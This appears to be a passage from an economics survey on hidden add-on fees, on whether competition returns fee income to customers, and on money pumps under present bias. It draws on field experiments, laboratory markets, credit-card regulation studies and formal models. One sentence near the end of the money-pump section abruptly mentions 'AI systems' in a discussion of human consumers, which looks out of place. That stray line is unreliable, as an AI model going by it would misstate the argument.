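Gabaix and Laibson suggest testing the theory by estimating αp̄/e for many different fees. This ratio is 1.4 in the 70 per cent town and 0.8 in the 40 per cent town. If the theory is right, firms will hide the fees for which the ratio is above 1 and be open about the others, even when the fees are at the same hotel. The test is demanding because it requires measuring how many customers are naive and how much trouble it is to avoid each fee.

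Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues (2018), in *Unshrouding*, tested the narrower question of what happens to a bank's business when it draws attention to an expensive add-on. They worked with Yapi Kredi, one of the largest banks in Turkey, which charged 60 per cent a year on overdrafts. Credit cards were generally much cheaper. Turkish banks rarely mentioned overdrafts to new customers, and left out the interest rate when promoting them to existing customers. Customers who logged in saw an amount "available to withdraw", which included money the bank would be lending them.

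Between September and December 2012, the bank sent text messages to 108,000 customers who could overdraw but hadn't done so in the previous three months. Half, chosen at random, got an offer of 50 per cent off overdraft interest, sometimes with a discount for using a debit card or paying bills automatically. The others got either a reminder that they could overdraw, which didn't mention the price, or one of the other discounts, with no mention of overdrafts.

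About 31 per cent of customers overdrew during the experiment. Those offered overdrafts at half price were 1.2 percentage points less likely to overdraw than those who got a reminder that didn't mention the price. If customers had already known what an overdraft cost, the discount should have made them use it more, or at least no less. The reminder without a price raised overdrafts by about 0.9 points compared with messages on other subjects.

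Combining these two figures puts customers who got the half-price offer only about 0.3 points below those who heard nothing about overdrafts, and that gap may well be due to chance. The evidence that mentioning the price puts people off is therefore weaker than the headline comparison suggests. But the bank still sold no more overdrafts after halving the price, and it did better when it mentioned the overdraft without the price.

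The combined offers had the largest effects. Offering a debit-card discount with the overdraft discount lowered overdrafts by 1.7 points compared with the plain reminder. The overdraft discount alone lowered them by 0.7 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Alan and colleagues think that mentioning overdrafts next to the kinds of payment that cause them reminded people to be careful. If anything, discounts on debit cards and automatic payments slightly increased the use of those services.

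Customers may have thought that half-price credit was too good to be true. Alan and colleagues reply that people who distrusted the bank should also have used its other services less, and there was no sign that they did. Distrust should also have lasted longer than the messages' effects. The effects of both the discount and the reminder were no longer statistically significant about two months after the messages stopped, and a single message had no measurable effect.

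These results suggest that a rival that exposed hidden prices would have to keep repeating its warning, and that the bank it criticised could respond with cheerful reminders that overdrafts were available. But no rival took part in the experiment. Yapi Kredi contacted its own customers about its own overdrafts and never stated the 60 per cent rate, so the study does not show how many people would have moved to a bank that advertised a lower rate.

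Turkish banks may also have had a simpler reason not to expose one another's prices. In July 2013 the country's competition authority fined 12 banks for fixing the prices of loans, including overdrafts. Such an agreement would keep banks from undercutting one another even without the curse of debiasing. It can't explain how customers responded to the text messages, but it makes the market a doubtful example of hidden prices surviving competition.

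### Sellers in a laboratory

In *Shrouding add-on information*, Normann and Wenzel (2019) studied how sellers behave. Participants played sellers in markets of two or four for 15 rounds. In each round, they chose a price from 0 to 10 and one of two actions, labelled only A and B, that stood for revealing and hiding an add-on fee. The seller with the lowest price won all the buyers, and sellers who tied shared them.

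If every seller hid the fee, the winner earned an extra 10 points per sale. If any seller revealed it, those who revealed it could earn an extra 5 and those who hid it earned nothing extra. Hiding the fee was therefore the more profitable choice only if every other seller hid it too. As in the theory, it was an equilibrium for all sellers to hide the fee and also for all of them to reveal it, regardless of how many sellers there were.

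Sellers hid the fee much more often in two-seller markets than in four-seller markets. When participants met new competitors each round, they hid it 73 per cent of the time with two sellers and 15 per cent with four. When the same competitors stayed together throughout, the figures were 73 and 29 per cent. Four sellers almost never all hid the fee in the same round, and one seller revealing it was enough to stop the others from benefiting by hiding it.

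When the same two sellers stayed together, they also seem to have used revealing the fee as a punishment. Such pairs always hid the fee in a version without price competition. They hid it less often when they also had to set prices, which Normann and Wenzel attribute to some sellers revealing it in response to a price cut. The threat apparently kept prices high, since the average selling price was 4.36 points, compared with 1.46 in a version where sellers had no fee to hide or reveal. A seller might therefore keep quiet about a rival's fees as part of a truce that also covers prices.

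The buyers were computer programs that behaved as the theory predicts, so the experiment couldn't test whether educated customers stay with the firm that hides its fees. It also let a single seller that revealed its fees inform the whole market at once, which few real advertisers can do. If several firms are needed to inform customers, the number of firms may still matter. In *Consumer myopia, competition and the incentives to unshroud add-on information*, Wenzel (2014) assumes that the effect of advertising depends on how many firms reveal their fees, and finds that hiding becomes less common as the number of competitors grows. That pattern doesn't always hold if revealing fees costs money.

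Normann and Wenzel cite contrary evidence. In an experiment by Kenan Kalayci, sellers could confuse buyers by giving a product more attributes, and they did so no less when they faced more competitors. Similarly, many companies sell cheap landline calls through a dialling code, yet their tariffs are bewildering. Normann and Wenzel's explanation is that tough competition drives firms to invent new things to hide. If so, the earlier laboratory result holds for a given fee, but a crowded market may still have more hidden fees in total.

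### Where firms do reveal their fees

Many firms are open about their charges. Oxera's *Hidden Charges* (2018) reports a review of 530 British online retailers, 40 per cent of which left compulsory charges out of the first price they showed. The other 60 per cent either included these charges from the start or had none.

Under the model, firms that reveal their fees should be common where most customers already know about the fee and where avoiding it is a real nuisance. They may also be the firms that can supply the add-on cheaply. Wenzel (2015), in *Partial shrouding in asymmetric markets*, finds that when firms' costs differ, those with low add-on costs can reveal their fees while those with high costs hide them.

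In the hotel example, suppose that 40 per cent of guests are naive. If parking costs the hotel nothing to provide, it earns $10 per guest by selling parking to everyone at $10, and $8 by selling it only to naive guests at $20. If each space costs the hotel $5, it earns $5 per guest by selling to everyone and $6 by selling only to naive guests. A hotel with the higher cost therefore has more to gain from keeping quiet about parking prices.

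A firm with a low fee can also gain by saying so, as the eBay sellers with low shipping charges did. Where customers want different things from an add-on, firms have to describe what they offer so that the right customers can find it. A hotel with a good spa will want people to know about it, but can still leave the price of a massage out of the advertisement.

When no seller gains by teaching customers about hidden prices, customers have to learn about them from others, such as consumer magazines. Gabaix and Laibson expect such sources to help but doubt that they are enough. Non-profit publishers are often short of money, and commercial ones can have an incentive to give bad advice. Personal finance magazines, for instance, tend to recommend that readers keep adjusting their investments, which gives readers a reason to buy the next issue.

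Regulators can require disclosure, but that works best when a single number covers most of what buyers need to know. For a printer, that number is the cost of ink per page. But a bank account has thousands of possible services and charges, and Gabaix and Laibson see no single figure that would summarize them.

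## Does competition hand the profits back to consumers?

In the shrouding model, firms return their fee income to customers through lower base prices, even if they have some market power. Heidhues and Kőszegi describe two firms whose customers each lean towards one seller or the other. Write c for the cost of the product, a for the hidden fee, α for the share of customers who are naive and pay it, and t for the strength of customers' attachment to a seller. Both firms charge a base price of

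p = c + t − αa

The average customer also brings in αa in fees, so each firm earns t per customer however large the fee is.

Naive customers gain more from competition than informed ones do. Suppose a product is worth $50 more to customers than it costs to make and carries a hidden fee of $20. A monopolist charges informed customers the product's full value, fee included, so they gain nothing. It charges naive customers the full value plus the fee, so they lose $20. Under perfect competition, customers gain $50 each whether they are all informed or all naive.

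If every market worked this way, hidden fees could not explain why an industry makes high profits year after year.

### High profits on credit cards

In 1991 the economist Lawrence Ausubel reported that American credit-card issuers earned far more than the rest of the banking industry, although the market looked competitive by the usual measures. Banks paid an average premium of about 20 per cent when they bought one another's card balances, which suggests they expected the profits to last. Ausubel thought customers' reluctance to switch cards would have to be implausibly strong to protect such profits. According to *Dynamic Competition in Deceptive Markets* (Johnen, 2015), searching and switching would have to cost a customer about $250 a month for every $1,000 of debt.

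Credit cards were still very profitable during the financial crisis. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues estimated that cards from the eight largest American card-issuing banks earned a return on equity above 10 per cent between April 2008 and January 2010, more than five times the average for financial firms. Customers with credit scores below 620 were the most profitable. They paid 23.3 per cent of their balances a year in fees and 20.6 per cent in interest, and the banks kept 7.9 per cent after bad debts and other costs.

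Competition did have some effect. Dou, Li and Ronen (2019), in *Does Price Regulation Affect Competition?*, cite research by Daniel Grodzicki that found issuers' mark-ups fell substantially after 1990. But considerable profit evidently remained, and the shrouding model alone can't explain it.

### A floor under the base price

*Inferior Products and Profitable Deception* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka, 2017) suggests that firms sometimes can't cut the base price far enough to return all their fee income. In the model, firms sell identical products and compete on a base price that everyone understands but that cannot go below some floor. Customers also pay a hidden fee. A customer who learns about the fee can avoid it only by not buying the product, unlike the hotel guest who takes a taxi to save on parking.

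Suppose a credit card costs a bank $40 to supply and is worth $58 to a customer, and hidden charges can bring in $100. Every bank gives its card away, collects the $100 and earns $60 per customer. Because the upfront price can't go below zero, no bank can attract more customers by cutting it further.

A bank could still explain the charges and offer lower ones. But customers who learn what a card really costs won't pay more than $58 for it, so charging a dollar or two less than the usual $100 wouldn't attract any of them. The bank would have to cut the total by $42 and would then earn at most $18 per customer.

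Whether that is worth doing depends on how many customers the bank already has. Write f for the price floor, a for the highest hidden fee, v for what the product is worth to a customer compared with doing without it, and s for the bank's share of the market. Hiding the fee is the better choice if

s(f + a − c) ≥ v − c

The left side is what the bank earns from its share of deceived customers. The right side is what it could earn by revealing its charges and winning the whole market. With 100 customers and three equal banks, each bank earns $2,000 by hiding its charges and could earn at most $1,800 by revealing them, so all three hide them. If a fourth bank enters, each earns only $1,500 by hiding, and revealing becomes more profitable. Competition then pushes the total price down to $40 and the profits disappear.

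More competitors can therefore end the deception, but only if the product is worth more to customers than it costs to supply. Suppose the card is worth $35 to customers instead of $58. An honest bank would lose at least $5 on every card, because customers who understood the charges would pay at most $35 for a card that costs $40 to supply. So no bank gains by revealing the charges, however many banks compete, and customers keep paying $100 for a card worth $35 to them.

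Informed customers change a bank's incentives only when the card is useful. If 20 of the 100 customers know about the charges and stay away, each of the three banks earns $1,600 by hiding them, less than the $1,800 a bank could earn by being honest and winning every customer. Informed customers would never buy the wasteful card at a price that covers the bank's costs, so they give the bank no reason to be honest about it.

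Heidhues and colleagues conclude that the existence of a better product can also keep an inferior one profitable. In the credit card example, where the card is worth $58 to customers, suppose that banks also offer a debit card that is worth $50, costs $20 to supply and openly sells for $20. Informed customers choose the debit card and gain $30. Naive customers choose the credit card because it looks free. If a bank explained the credit card's charges, it would have to sell the card for $28 to match the debit card, which is $12 less than the credit card costs to supply. Explaining the charges would therefore only drive the bank's customers to debit cards, on which it makes no profit.

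The same reasoning can be applied to mutual funds. Investors seem to overlook yearly management fees, so fund companies would be expected to compete by paying people to join, but American law forbids funds from favouring new investors over existing ones in this way. A company that mostly sells cheap index funds could gain by explaining the fees, as Vanguard does to some extent, if it earns something on those funds. But if the company's margin on index funds is small and explaining is expensive, it will reach only the investors who are easiest to teach.

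The model also implies that where many firms profit from a hidden fee, the product must be worse than the alternatives, because otherwise some small firm would have revealed the fee. This conclusion assumes that one firm can inform every customer for free, which Heidhues and colleagues call unrealistically extreme. They show that deception becomes more likely if informing people is expensive or reaches only some of them. So in a real market, a useful product might carry hidden fees for years just because advertising costs too much.

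### Why a firm might not cut its price further

A price floor can arise without a law. If a bank paid people to take a credit card, some would take the money and do their spending with another card. If a manufacturer paid people to take its printers, they would take more than they needed. Very low prices can also make buyers suspect a catch. Heidhues and Kőszegi point out that this suspicion can keep prices up, since firms would compete harder for customers who suspected nothing.

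Hotel room prices probably don't reach the floor. A room costs a fair amount to supply, and guests will spend only so much on parking and the minibar, so a hotel can return all of that income to guests through a lower room price and still charge something for the room.

Johnen doubts that the price floor applies even to banks, because they can require a minimum level of use, such as a minimum monthly deposit. Many card issuers do pay bonuses to new customers. But even without a rigid floor at zero, the argument holds if cutting the upfront price attracts a larger share of unprofitable customers than cutting an openly stated total price would, as Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka (2016) explain in *Exploitative Innovation*.

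Shareholders may not end up with the money. A bank in the example earns $60 once it has a customer, but it may spend most of that on finding customers. Payday lenders similarly charge high fees but make ordinary profits because so many shops share the customers. Firms also have more reason to advertise the deceptive product than the honest one. Murooka's dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral Industrial Organization*, includes a model in which some of the money goes to brokers and financial advisers. They earn high commissions despite competing with one another, because the seller of a deceptive product has to pay them not to explain it.

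### Investing in new hidden fees

Most new fees are easy to copy once a firm has invented them. A rival can read a bank's terms and print the same ones a month later. In an ordinary market, this would discourage firms from inventing fees. Heidhues and colleagues give the example of a product that costs $100 to make and carries a hidden charge of $50, so competition pushes the base price down to $50. If one firm finds a way to raise the hidden charge to $70 and its rivals can raise theirs only to $60, it can match their new base price of $40 and keep $10 per customer, but it keeps nothing if they can also charge $70.

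This may be why printer makers have put effort into patents and design changes that rivals cannot easily copy and that stop customers from using other firms' cartridges.

With a price floor, a firm can profit from inventing a fee even if every rival copies it. In the earlier example, three banks share 100 customers and give away a card worth $58. If one bank invents a $9 charge and the others copy it, the upfront price can't fall, so each bank earns another $300. But if a bank invents an improvement that makes everyone's card worth $3 more, it earns nothing extra, because rivals copy it and each bank keeps the same customers at the same price. The improvement can even hurt the banks, because a bank that is honest about its charges could now earn $2,100, more than the $2,000 it earns by hiding them. One bank then reveals the charges, and all three lose their profits.

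With four banks, the inventor of a fee may want to teach it to the others. If all four hide their charges, each earns $1,500. A bank could earn $1,800 by disclosing them, so at least one does, and with prices in the open nobody makes a profit. If all four adopt a new $15 charge, each earns $1,875 by hiding its charges, slightly more than the $1,800 from disclosing. The inventor can therefore earn that $1,875 only if its rivals adopt the new charge too.

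In their 2016 paper, Heidhues and colleagues note that card issuers quickly copied each other's teaser rates and complicated repayment schedules, and that many share data through a service that reports on current fee practices. Hotels could also invent fees for changing a booking, but they seem less interested in doing so. This contrast fits the theory, though the researchers acknowledge other plausible explanations.

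### What a firm knows about its customers

Johnen shows how firms can profit from naive customers without a price floor. After a year or two, a bank can see from its records which customers run up fees. Its rivals can't see this, and the customers can't tell them, because naive customers expect to avoid the fees just as sophisticated ones do.

In the earlier example, a bank's accounts cost $100 a year to run but sell for $70, because half its customers are naive and pay $60 in unforeseen fees. If the bank learns which customers are naive, it can raise the price to $100 for the sophisticated ones, which just covers their cost, and leave it at $70 for the naive ones. Each naive customer then brings in $130 including fees, which gives the bank a $30 profit.

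If a rival offered $69 to win these profitable customers, it would also attract the sophisticated ones, who are paying $100. The rival would then collect $69 plus an average of $30 in fees and lose a dollar on each account. In Johnen's full model, rivals vary their offers unpredictably but face the same problem. If all customers were rational, the bank would earn nothing from knowing their habits, because each customer would pick the offer that suited them.

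Johnen finds that banks may hold back from competing away this future profit through better terms for new customers. A bank with no customers has nothing to lose by educating everyone about fees, which would reduce the other banks' profits. Each bank therefore prefers its rivals to have a decent share of the market.

Johnen proposes giving rivals the same data. In the example, another bank could then offer naive customers an account for $41, collect the $60 in fees and make a $1 profit. Competition would bring a naive customer's total down to $100, even if that customer never learned about the fees. The idea is clever, but it would let every bank know which customers are bad at avoiding fees.

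Some indirect evidence supports the theory. Johnen cites work by Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who found that default risk and other observable traits explain only about half of the large differences in what cardholders pay to borrow. Issuers may base the remaining differences on private knowledge of who is naive, but some borrowers may also just shop around more.

### Errors that help every seller

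Firms can also earn a mark-up from errors that don't favour any particular product. In a model that Laibson describes, buyers judge each product's value with some random error and choose the one that looks best after subtracting its price. Different buyers overrate different products, so each seller ends up with customers who overrate its product and can charge them more than cost.

More sellers should reduce the mark-up, but how quickly depends on how buyers' errors in valuing products are distributed. Under a uniform distribution, every error up to some limit is equally likely. With a thousand sellers, a buyer overrates many products by close to that limit, so the buyer's favourite is nearly tied with the next best and a rival can win the sale with a small price cut. A bell curve has no such limit, so the product a buyer overrates most usually stays some way ahead of the runner-up, however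 many sellers there are.

| Number of sellers | Mark-up with bell-curve errors | Mark-up with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 61% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 0.001% |

The percentages compare each mark-up with the one for ten sellers. If the errors follow a bell curve, the mark-up shrinks in proportion to 1/√(ln n), where n is the number of sellers. Going from ten sellers to a thousand cuts the mark-up by only about half.

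The mark-up is also proportional to the size of the errors, so firms gain by making their products harder to compare. But the same mathematics applies if buyers have different tastes and make no errors. Someone who pays extra for the coffee they like best isn't being exploited, and we can't tell from a high mark-up alone, even in a market with many firms, whether buyers are mistaken about the products or prefer different ones.

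### Who pays

When competition does return the fee income to customers, teaching some of them to avoid the fee can raise what the others pay. Suppose a product costs $50 to supply, carries a $50 hidden fee, and has only naive buyers. Competition pushes the base price down to zero, and everyone pays $50. If a consumer group then teaches half of the buyers to avoid the fee, average fee income drops to $25 per customer, so the base price rises to $25. The educated half now pay $25, and the other half pay $75.

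With a price floor, educating some customers comes at the expense of shareholders instead of other customers. If firms can't charge less than $25 for the base product, naive customers pay $75 before anyone is educated, and firms earn $25 on each of them. Educating half the customers wipes out that profit, but the other half still pay $75.

Heidhues and Kőszegi describe a cross-subsidy in British banking that a judge called a "reverse Robin Hood exercise". Most accounts have no monthly charge, and a minority of customers pay the overdraft fees. These customers have much lower incomes than the rest, and many of them pay the fees repeatedly.

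Some of what consumers lose is not gained by anyone else. A hidden fee makes a product look cheap, so people buy it who would be better off without it. Heidhues and Kőszegi roughly calculated that this excess buying could be as large as half the market for American credit cards, though the result depends heavily on how much borrowing responds to its price.

### What happened when Congress capped card fees

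If competition returns all fee income to customers, a law that caps fees should make other prices rise enough to replace the lost income. Banks warned of this when Congress passed the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act in May 2009. From February 2010, issuers could charge for exceeding a credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees beforehand. From August, they could generally charge at most $25 for a late payment, or $35 if the customer had another recent late payment.

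Late fees might have a rational purpose, as Bar-Gill and Bubb explain in *Credit Card Pricing*. A missed payment is evidence that a borrower is riskier than the bank thought, and the fee adjusts the price to match. If banks charged late fees for this reason and then lost them, they would likely look for another way to charge risky borrowers more. If they charged the fees because customers overlooked them, they would likely raise other prices that customers overlook and, in a competitive market, some that customers notice.

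Agarwal and colleagues studied how banks responded to the law, using monthly records of about 160 million accounts. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which the same banks issued in much the same way, so the business cards suggest what would have happened to consumer cards without the law. Before the law passed, fees and interest charges on the two kinds of card had moved together.

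The caps reduced fees by 1.6 per cent of balances a year, or about $11.9 billion across the country. Customers with credit scores below 660 saved 5.3 per cent of their balances. Agarwal and colleagues' best estimate is that banks recovered about none of the fees lost on these customers through higher interest charges, but the margin of error was wide enough that they could have recovered up to 61 per cent. Credit limits didn't fall noticeably either, and banks didn't collect more from merchants.

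This is strong evidence that competition had not returned all of the fee income to customers, at least over the two years that the data cover. Market power alone doesn't explain the result, because in the two-firm model above the base price would still have risen to replace the fees. A price floor would explain it, since a bank whose upfront price is stuck at the floor would lose the fee income without changing that price. But Agarwal and colleagues treat interest as the price customers watch, while Heidhues and colleagues treat it as the price they overlook, so the study doesn't show which model is right.

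Banks may also have kept interest rates down to avoid provoking more regulation. Agarwal and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the banks' lobby was publicly claiming that the law had raised rates.

Later work also finds that borrowers gained on average, but that some lost. Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, studies another part of the same law, which stopped issuers from freely raising a customer's interest rate. Before the law, issuers raised rates this way on about half of all accounts with debt each year, and afterwards on almost none. Issuers could no longer start everyone at a low rate and raise it for those who turned out to be risky or unlikely to leave, so the lowest rates went up.

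Nelson estimates that the new price was more than over 30 per cent of the safest borrowers with poor credit scores were willing to pay. But average prices and bank profits fell, and borrowers as a group gained at every level of credit score. These gains depended on high mark-ups before the law, which were above 40 per cent for the typical borrower with a poor score. The same law might have left borrowers worse off in a market with thin margins.

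Dou and colleagues are more critical. They studied card offers sent by post between 2001 and 2016, again using business cards for comparison. Before the law, when rivals changed their interest rates by one percentage point, an issuer changed its own by about half a point in the same direction. After it, this response shrank by about 40 per cent, mostly because issuers stopped following rivals' cuts. The gap between the rates issuers offered and the government's borrowing rate also widened compared with business cards.

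This can be consistent with the finding that interest didn't rise, because the two studies measure different things. Agarwal and colleagues measured what customers paid through the end of 2011, mostly on existing accounts. The data on postal offers run five years longer and show the starting rates on new cards. Banks may therefore have slowly recovered some of the lost fee income from new customers after the first study ended. But an issuer that can't easily raise a rate later has reason to start higher even if it isn't trying to replace lost fees.

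## Can competition stop money pumps without making people consistent?

Competition often fails to protect people from hidden fees, but it can protect them completely from a money pump, a series of acceptable trades that leaves someone with strictly less than they started with. Economists have long used money pumps to argue that they can ignore inconsistent preferences. Laibson describes two versions of this argument. The first is that people with such preferences go bankrupt and stop being important to the economy. The second is that such preferences must be rare because we rarely see anyone lose money this way. The second version fails if competition can stop the losses without changing the preferences.

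### Three days of food

Laibson's example concerns a consumer called Naif. Suppose she owns 3 units of food for Monday, 2 for Tuesday and 1 for Wednesday, or (3, 2, 1) for short. Write c₁, c₂ and c₃ for what she eats on the three days. On Monday she ranks her options by

ln c₁ + ½ (ln c₂ + ln c₃)

and on Tuesday by

ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃

The logarithms mean that each extra bite adds less than the one before. The ½ is Naif's present bias (β in the earlier formula), and she has no ordinary impatience. On Monday she gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight and expects to still do so on Tuesday. But when Tuesday comes, she gives it twice the weight of Wednesday.

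Suppose only one trader deals with her, and the trader can move food between days at no cost. On Monday the trader offers to swap her (3, 2, 1) for (2.91, 1.46, 1.46). By Monday's formula both are worth 1.445, so she has no reason to refuse, and the trader could add a tiny amount of food to make her prefer the swap. She gives up 0.09 units on Monday and 0.54 on Tuesday and gets 0.46 more on Wednesday, so the trader keeps about 0.17 units.

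The trader comes back on Tuesday. Naif now has 1.46 units for each of the two remaining days, and the trader offers her 1.84 for Tuesday and 0.92 for Wednesday instead. By Tuesday's formula both plans are worth 0.564, so she accepts again, and the trader keeps another 0.16.

Over the three days Naif eats (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), less on every day than the (3, 2, 1) she started with. The trader has taken about 0.33 of her 6 units.

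A sophisticated person with the same preferences would know that on Tuesday she will redivide whatever is left, with twice as much for Tuesday as for Wednesday. So on Monday she values an even split no more than the uneven one she will turn it into. Laibson shows that the least she would accept is (3, 2, 1) itself, so the trader earns nothing.

Suppose many traders compete for Naif's business. They undercut one another until she can swap one unit of food on any day for one unit on any other. On Monday she chooses (3, 1.5, 1.5), which she likes better than anything the lone trader offered. On Tuesday she swaps half a unit of Wednesday's food for half a unit of Tuesday's, and ends up with (3, 2, 1).

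| Naif's food | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After Monday's trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After Tuesday's trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

With competing traders, Naif changes her mind on Tuesday just as she did before, but it costs her nothing.

### Why no one can lose everything they trade

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove much more generally that in a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, however wrong their beliefs about their own future behaviour are.

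*Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) sets out the assumptions the theorem needs for three periods. Consumers know current and future prices, and those prices do not change as time passes. Consumers always want more. Their preferences are separable over time, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of a value for each period, so Monday's dinner does not affect how much they want food on Tuesday.

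The main idea of the proof is bookkeeping. Write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the prices and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for what a person owns at the start. At fixed prices, whatever they buy is worth exactly as much as what they sell in return. If they never leave any wealth unused, then after any number of trades

p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + p₃e₃

A money pump would leave consumers with less on at least one day and no more on any other. The left side would then be smaller than the right, which is impossible.

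Separability matters because without it a person might choose to leave wealth unused. Selden and Wei adapt an example from Laibson and Yariv in which a person cares on Monday only about Wednesday's food, but on Tuesday wants to maximise

ln(c₁ + αc₂ + c₃) + c₂

where α lies between 0 and 1. With these tastes, she buys less for Wednesday when she is richer. Let α be ½, suppose she eats nothing on Monday, and let a unit cost $1.50 for Tuesday and $1 for Wednesday. If she has $2 on Tuesday, she buys half a unit for Wednesday. If she has only $1, she buys a whole unit. On Monday, if she foresees this, she will want to give away half of her $2.

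She loses the dollar because she is sophisticated, whereas foresight protected the other consumers. If her preferences were separable and she enjoyed Monday's food at all, she would spend any surplus on a bigger dinner that day instead of giving it away.

### What the absence of losses doesn't show

The theorem's most important consequence is that, as Laibson and Yariv put it, the absence of money pumps does not in itself distinguish people with consistent preferences from people with inconsistent ones. Someone who never loses money to a money pump may have inconsistent preferences but be protected by competition among traders.

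In Naif's case, even a complete record of her meals would not help. Selden and Wei show that with logarithmic preferences like hers, what a present-biased person ends up eating is exactly what some person with stable preferences would have chosen. Their formula, applied to Naif, gives a person who ranks plans by

ln c₁ + ⅔ ln c₂ + ⅓ ln c₃

and who never changes their mind. With 6 units to divide at equal prices, this person spends a half on Monday, a third on Tuesday and a sixth on Wednesday, which is (3, 2, 1). Their trades would give Naif away, because she buys food for Wednesday and sells it again a day later, while the consistent person, who owned (3, 2, 1) to begin with, does not trade at all.

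This exact match depends on the logarithms and generally fails for other preferences. But in an earlier version of their paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that, under mild conditions, a model with consistent preferences can explain any pattern of purchases in a single market. Such a model would predict badly in a different market. The 2007 version emphasizes the differences more and includes a test that consistent consumers should pass.

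Competition also gives Naif no reason to change, because the traders' rivalry protects her. If all but one of them left, the last could take 0.33 units from her next time. A competitive market can therefore remove the losses from exploitation that are expected to make AI systems consistent.

### When each trade costs something

Even with competition, Naif trades twice and ends up where she began. This is harmless if trading is free. Suppose instead that each trade uses up 0.05 units of food in paperwork. Both trades still look worthwhile to her when she makes them, but she ends up with about (2.98, 1.95, 0.98), which is less on every day than she started with. This is a money pump, although nobody profits from it if the charge only covers the paperwork.

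A sophisticated person would avoid this loss, because on Monday she would foresee that Tuesday's trade would undo the first one, and would keep her (3, 2, 1). This agrees with the general result in the 2004 version, where Yariv and Laibson find that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if people have wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. So competition with trading costs may put some pressure on inconsistent people, but those who correctly predict their own behaviour can escape it while remaining present-biased.

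### Trades that leave every self worse off

A person can do badly without losing to a money pump. In Laibson's example, somebody with Naif's preferences begins with (2.5, 2, 1.5). Competing traders again swap food one for one between days, and she ends up with (3, 2, 1). She still has a total of 6 units, so the theorem holds. But judged by her preferences on each of the three days, she would have been better off without the traders.

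| Judged on | Value of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Value of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Tuesday | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Wednesday | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Her standards change from day to day, but here they all agree.

If she is naive, she moves on Monday to (3, 1.5, 1.5), which she values at 1.50, and wrongly expects to stick to it. More surprisingly, a sophisticated person ends up with the same outcome. She knows that she will be free to trade on Tuesday, and that if she keeps her 2.5 units for Monday, she will turn the rest into 2.33 for Tuesday and 1.17 for Wednesday. On Monday she values that at only 1.42. Since she can't stop herself from trading away Wednesday's food on Tuesday, she may as well eat more on Monday.

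She could escape by paying somebody on Monday to hold her to the original plan. Laibson thinks this would be difficult. A useful contract would have to allow for illness and other surprises, and it would work only if nobody else were willing to help her out of it on Tuesday. A mistake in the contract would also be dangerous, because she couldn't change it. A naive person would never ask for such a contract.

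### Where the theorem stops

The theorem describes markets in equilibrium, but an equilibrium may not exist. Gabrieli and Ghosal show that a simple three-period economy can have no competitive equilibrium if people's preferences are inconsistent over time. Prices may also change. Selden and Wei analyze a case where everyone is naive in the same way, so on Tuesday they all want to trade in the same direction, and prices generally differ from what Monday's prices implied. The bookkeeping argument then fails, but this doesn't mean that anyone is actually money-pumped.

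The theorem doesn't cover most of the retail contracts that economists have studied, for two more ordinary reasons. First, it assumes that consumers know prices, even if they are wrong about themselves, whereas a bank customer who overlooks the overdraft charge is wrong about a price. Second, it assumes that consumers can always go to another trader. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Murooka point out that firms often charge the unexpectedly high price after the customer has started doing business with them. A hotel guest who needs to park, for example, is by then dealing with something close to a monopolist, even if many hotels competed for the booking.

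The gym member is a closer match for Naif, because both know the price and misjudge themselves. But on Tuesday Naif can sell Wednesday's food to the highest bidder, while a member who has lost interest in exercise can't sell next month's membership at the going rate. The member can only cancel, which takes effort and means dealing with the one firm that gains if they don't. A subscriber who has forgotten about a service is an even weaker match, since the theorem assumes that people review their position in every period and make the best trade they can see.

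A hidden fee isn't necessarily a money pump, either. The bank customer who pays $130 a year gets an account for it, and may prefer an account at that price to no account. They are $60 worse off than if they had foreseen the fees, but a theorem about people who end up with strictly less than they started with would not rule out that loss.

### A market that exploits people who copy good luck

*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) describes exploitation that takes place through a market. In the model, consumers decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one person who has already bought it, and they buy if that person did well. They are much like a patient who pays a quack after hearing of one recovery.

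Suppose a seller designs a lottery for such people in which nine buyers in ten gain $1 and the tenth loses $20, an average loss of $1.10. Anyone who asks a single earlier buyer has a 90 per cent chance of hearing from a winner, so nine people in ten buy something that costs them money on average. The seller would do much worse with a lottery that gave one buyer in ten a large prize, because most people would then ask a loser.

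Rubinstein and Spiegler show that these buyers can be exploited in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Since the asset pays nothing, a buyer can profit only by reselling it for more, and the last buyer loses everything they paid.

Rubinstein and Spiegler use "money pump" more broadly than Laibson and Yariv do in their theorem, to mean any harmful trade that a person will accept. The two results do not conflict, because Laibson and Yariv let people be wrong about what they will want later, while Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers are wrong about what they are buying. Competition in a market with known prices stops firms from exploiting the first mistake but may do nothing to stop them from exploiting the second.

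### Why money pumps are rare in real life

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for studies in which someone with circular preferences was repeatedly exploited. They found 107 articles on the subject but no examples. Very few researchers seem to have tested for such exploitation, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. In a second search, on people who rank the same options differently depending on how they are asked, only 4 of 1,036 articles tested whether this cost them money.

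Philosophers who use money pumps to argue about rationality do not need them to be common. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires only that an otherwise rational person would, in "some possible situation", pay for something they could have kept for free, knowing in advance what decisions they faced. Naif might not count, because she did not know what she would want on Tuesday. Since the argument is only about what could happen, it does not explain why money pumps are so rare.

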